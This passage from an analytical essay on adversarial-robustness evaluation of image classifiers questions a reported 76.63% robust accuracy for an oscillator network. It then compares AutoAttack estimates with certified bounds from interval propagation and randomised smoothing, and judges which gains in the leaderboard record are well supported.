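*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy for a network of coupled oscillators. Each oscillator's state is a direction on a circle, and neighbouring oscillators pull one another towards agreement, which might prevent a small disturbance from growing. The network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another before it learns to classify. Because the oscillators start in random positions, the paper uses a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 runs.

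Their other tests show that 76.63% is too high. Perturbations computed on a separate ResNet-50 reduced the network's accuracy to 70.59%. An attack with access to the network's own gradients should normally do better than one designed for a different network, so the AutoAttack version probably missed many failures. The true figure is at most 70.59%, below the 73.71% record. It could be lower, because the two attacks may succeed on different images.

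The same test casts doubt on the benefit of the predictive training:

| Network | AutoAttack with averaging | Perturbations from a ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillators only | 64.98% | 67.05% |
| Oscillators with predictive training | 76.63% | 70.59% |
| Difference | 11.65 points | 3.54 points |

Predictive training may therefore have made the network more robust and also made its gradients less useful to an attacker. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks could lower the score. They argue against gradient masking because random search left 81.81% accuracy, more than the gradient-based attack did. But a gradient-based attack can beat random search and still miss most of the network's failures.

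Their comparison with earlier defences also lists DiffPure at 71.29% robust accuracy, although Lee and Kim had already shown that this kind of evaluation greatly overestimates DiffPure's robustness. Still, a robust accuracy near 70% without adversarial training would be remarkable, so the network is worth testing independently.

### Proofs of robustness

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because it counts only images with a proof of robustness. A common proof method calculates the range of values that each part of a network can take when the input varies within the budget. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within that budget can succeed.

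The calculated ranges are often much too wide. Suppose an input can vary from −1 to 1, two units copy it, and the network subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but a method that tracks each unit's range separately gives −2 to 2, because it ignores that the two copies are always equal. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer, so a proof can fail even when no attack exists.

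Researchers can train networks to keep these ranges narrow, but this restricts what the networks can learn. A five-layer network from 2020, listed on RobustBench, has 32.24% certified accuracy at 8/255 and only 44.73% clean accuracy. At the much easier budget of 2/255, the best certified accuracy had reached 62.84% by 2023, according to the comparison Zhang and Sun used to support their proposed ceiling.

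Randomised smoothing is an alternative that works with larger networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. With the usual Gaussian noise, the guarantee covers perturbations up to some ℓ2 size. To cover the whole ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, that size must be at least 1.74, because a perturbation can change all 3,072 colour values by 8/255. This is more than three times the budget of 0.5 in the standard ℓ2 test.

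The scores of 32.24% and 73.71% belong to different networks, so the 41-point gap between them does not measure the uncertainty about either one. The five-layer network scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between 32.24% and 32.64%, a range of 0.4 points, or 40 test images. Croce and Hein give a similar example on MNIST, where a network with a certified accuracy of 93.32% scores 93.96% under AutoAttack.

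AutoAttack's estimates are thus almost exact in two cases where proofs can check them. However, the training that makes a network easy to verify may also make it easy to attack, so AutoAttack may be less accurate on a WRN-94-16. No comparable proof gives a useful lower bound for that network, so its true robust accuracy could in principle be well below 73.71%.

### How much of the rise is secure

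The rise from 44.04% to 73.71% is well supported. Both networks come from standard adversarial training, without randomness or added filters, and stronger attacks have barely changed the scores of many similar networks. Mądry and colleagues' network scored three points lower under AutoAttack than in the original test. Even if a future attack lowered the WRN-94-16's score by three points and left the older network's unchanged, the rise would still be almost 27 points.

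The further increase to 75.28% is not well established, because it depends on MeanSparse. The 74.97% robust accuracy of Wu and colleagues' transformer is more credible, since it also comes from adversarial training without an added defence. Its lead over the WRN-94-16 is 126 test images. Confirming this lead would require an independent evaluation with attacks suited to transformers, including perturbations computed on other robust networks.

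Researchers could also use proofs to test whether the attacks are becoming less reliable. They could follow the recipes of the record-setting networks to train a series of networks small enough to verify exactly, then compare each one's true robust accuracy with its AutoAttack score. If the difference stayed below one percentage point as the networks grew and trained on more generated images, the scores of the largest networks would be easier to trust. A widening difference would mean that part of the measured progress comes from perturbations that AutoAttack fails to find.
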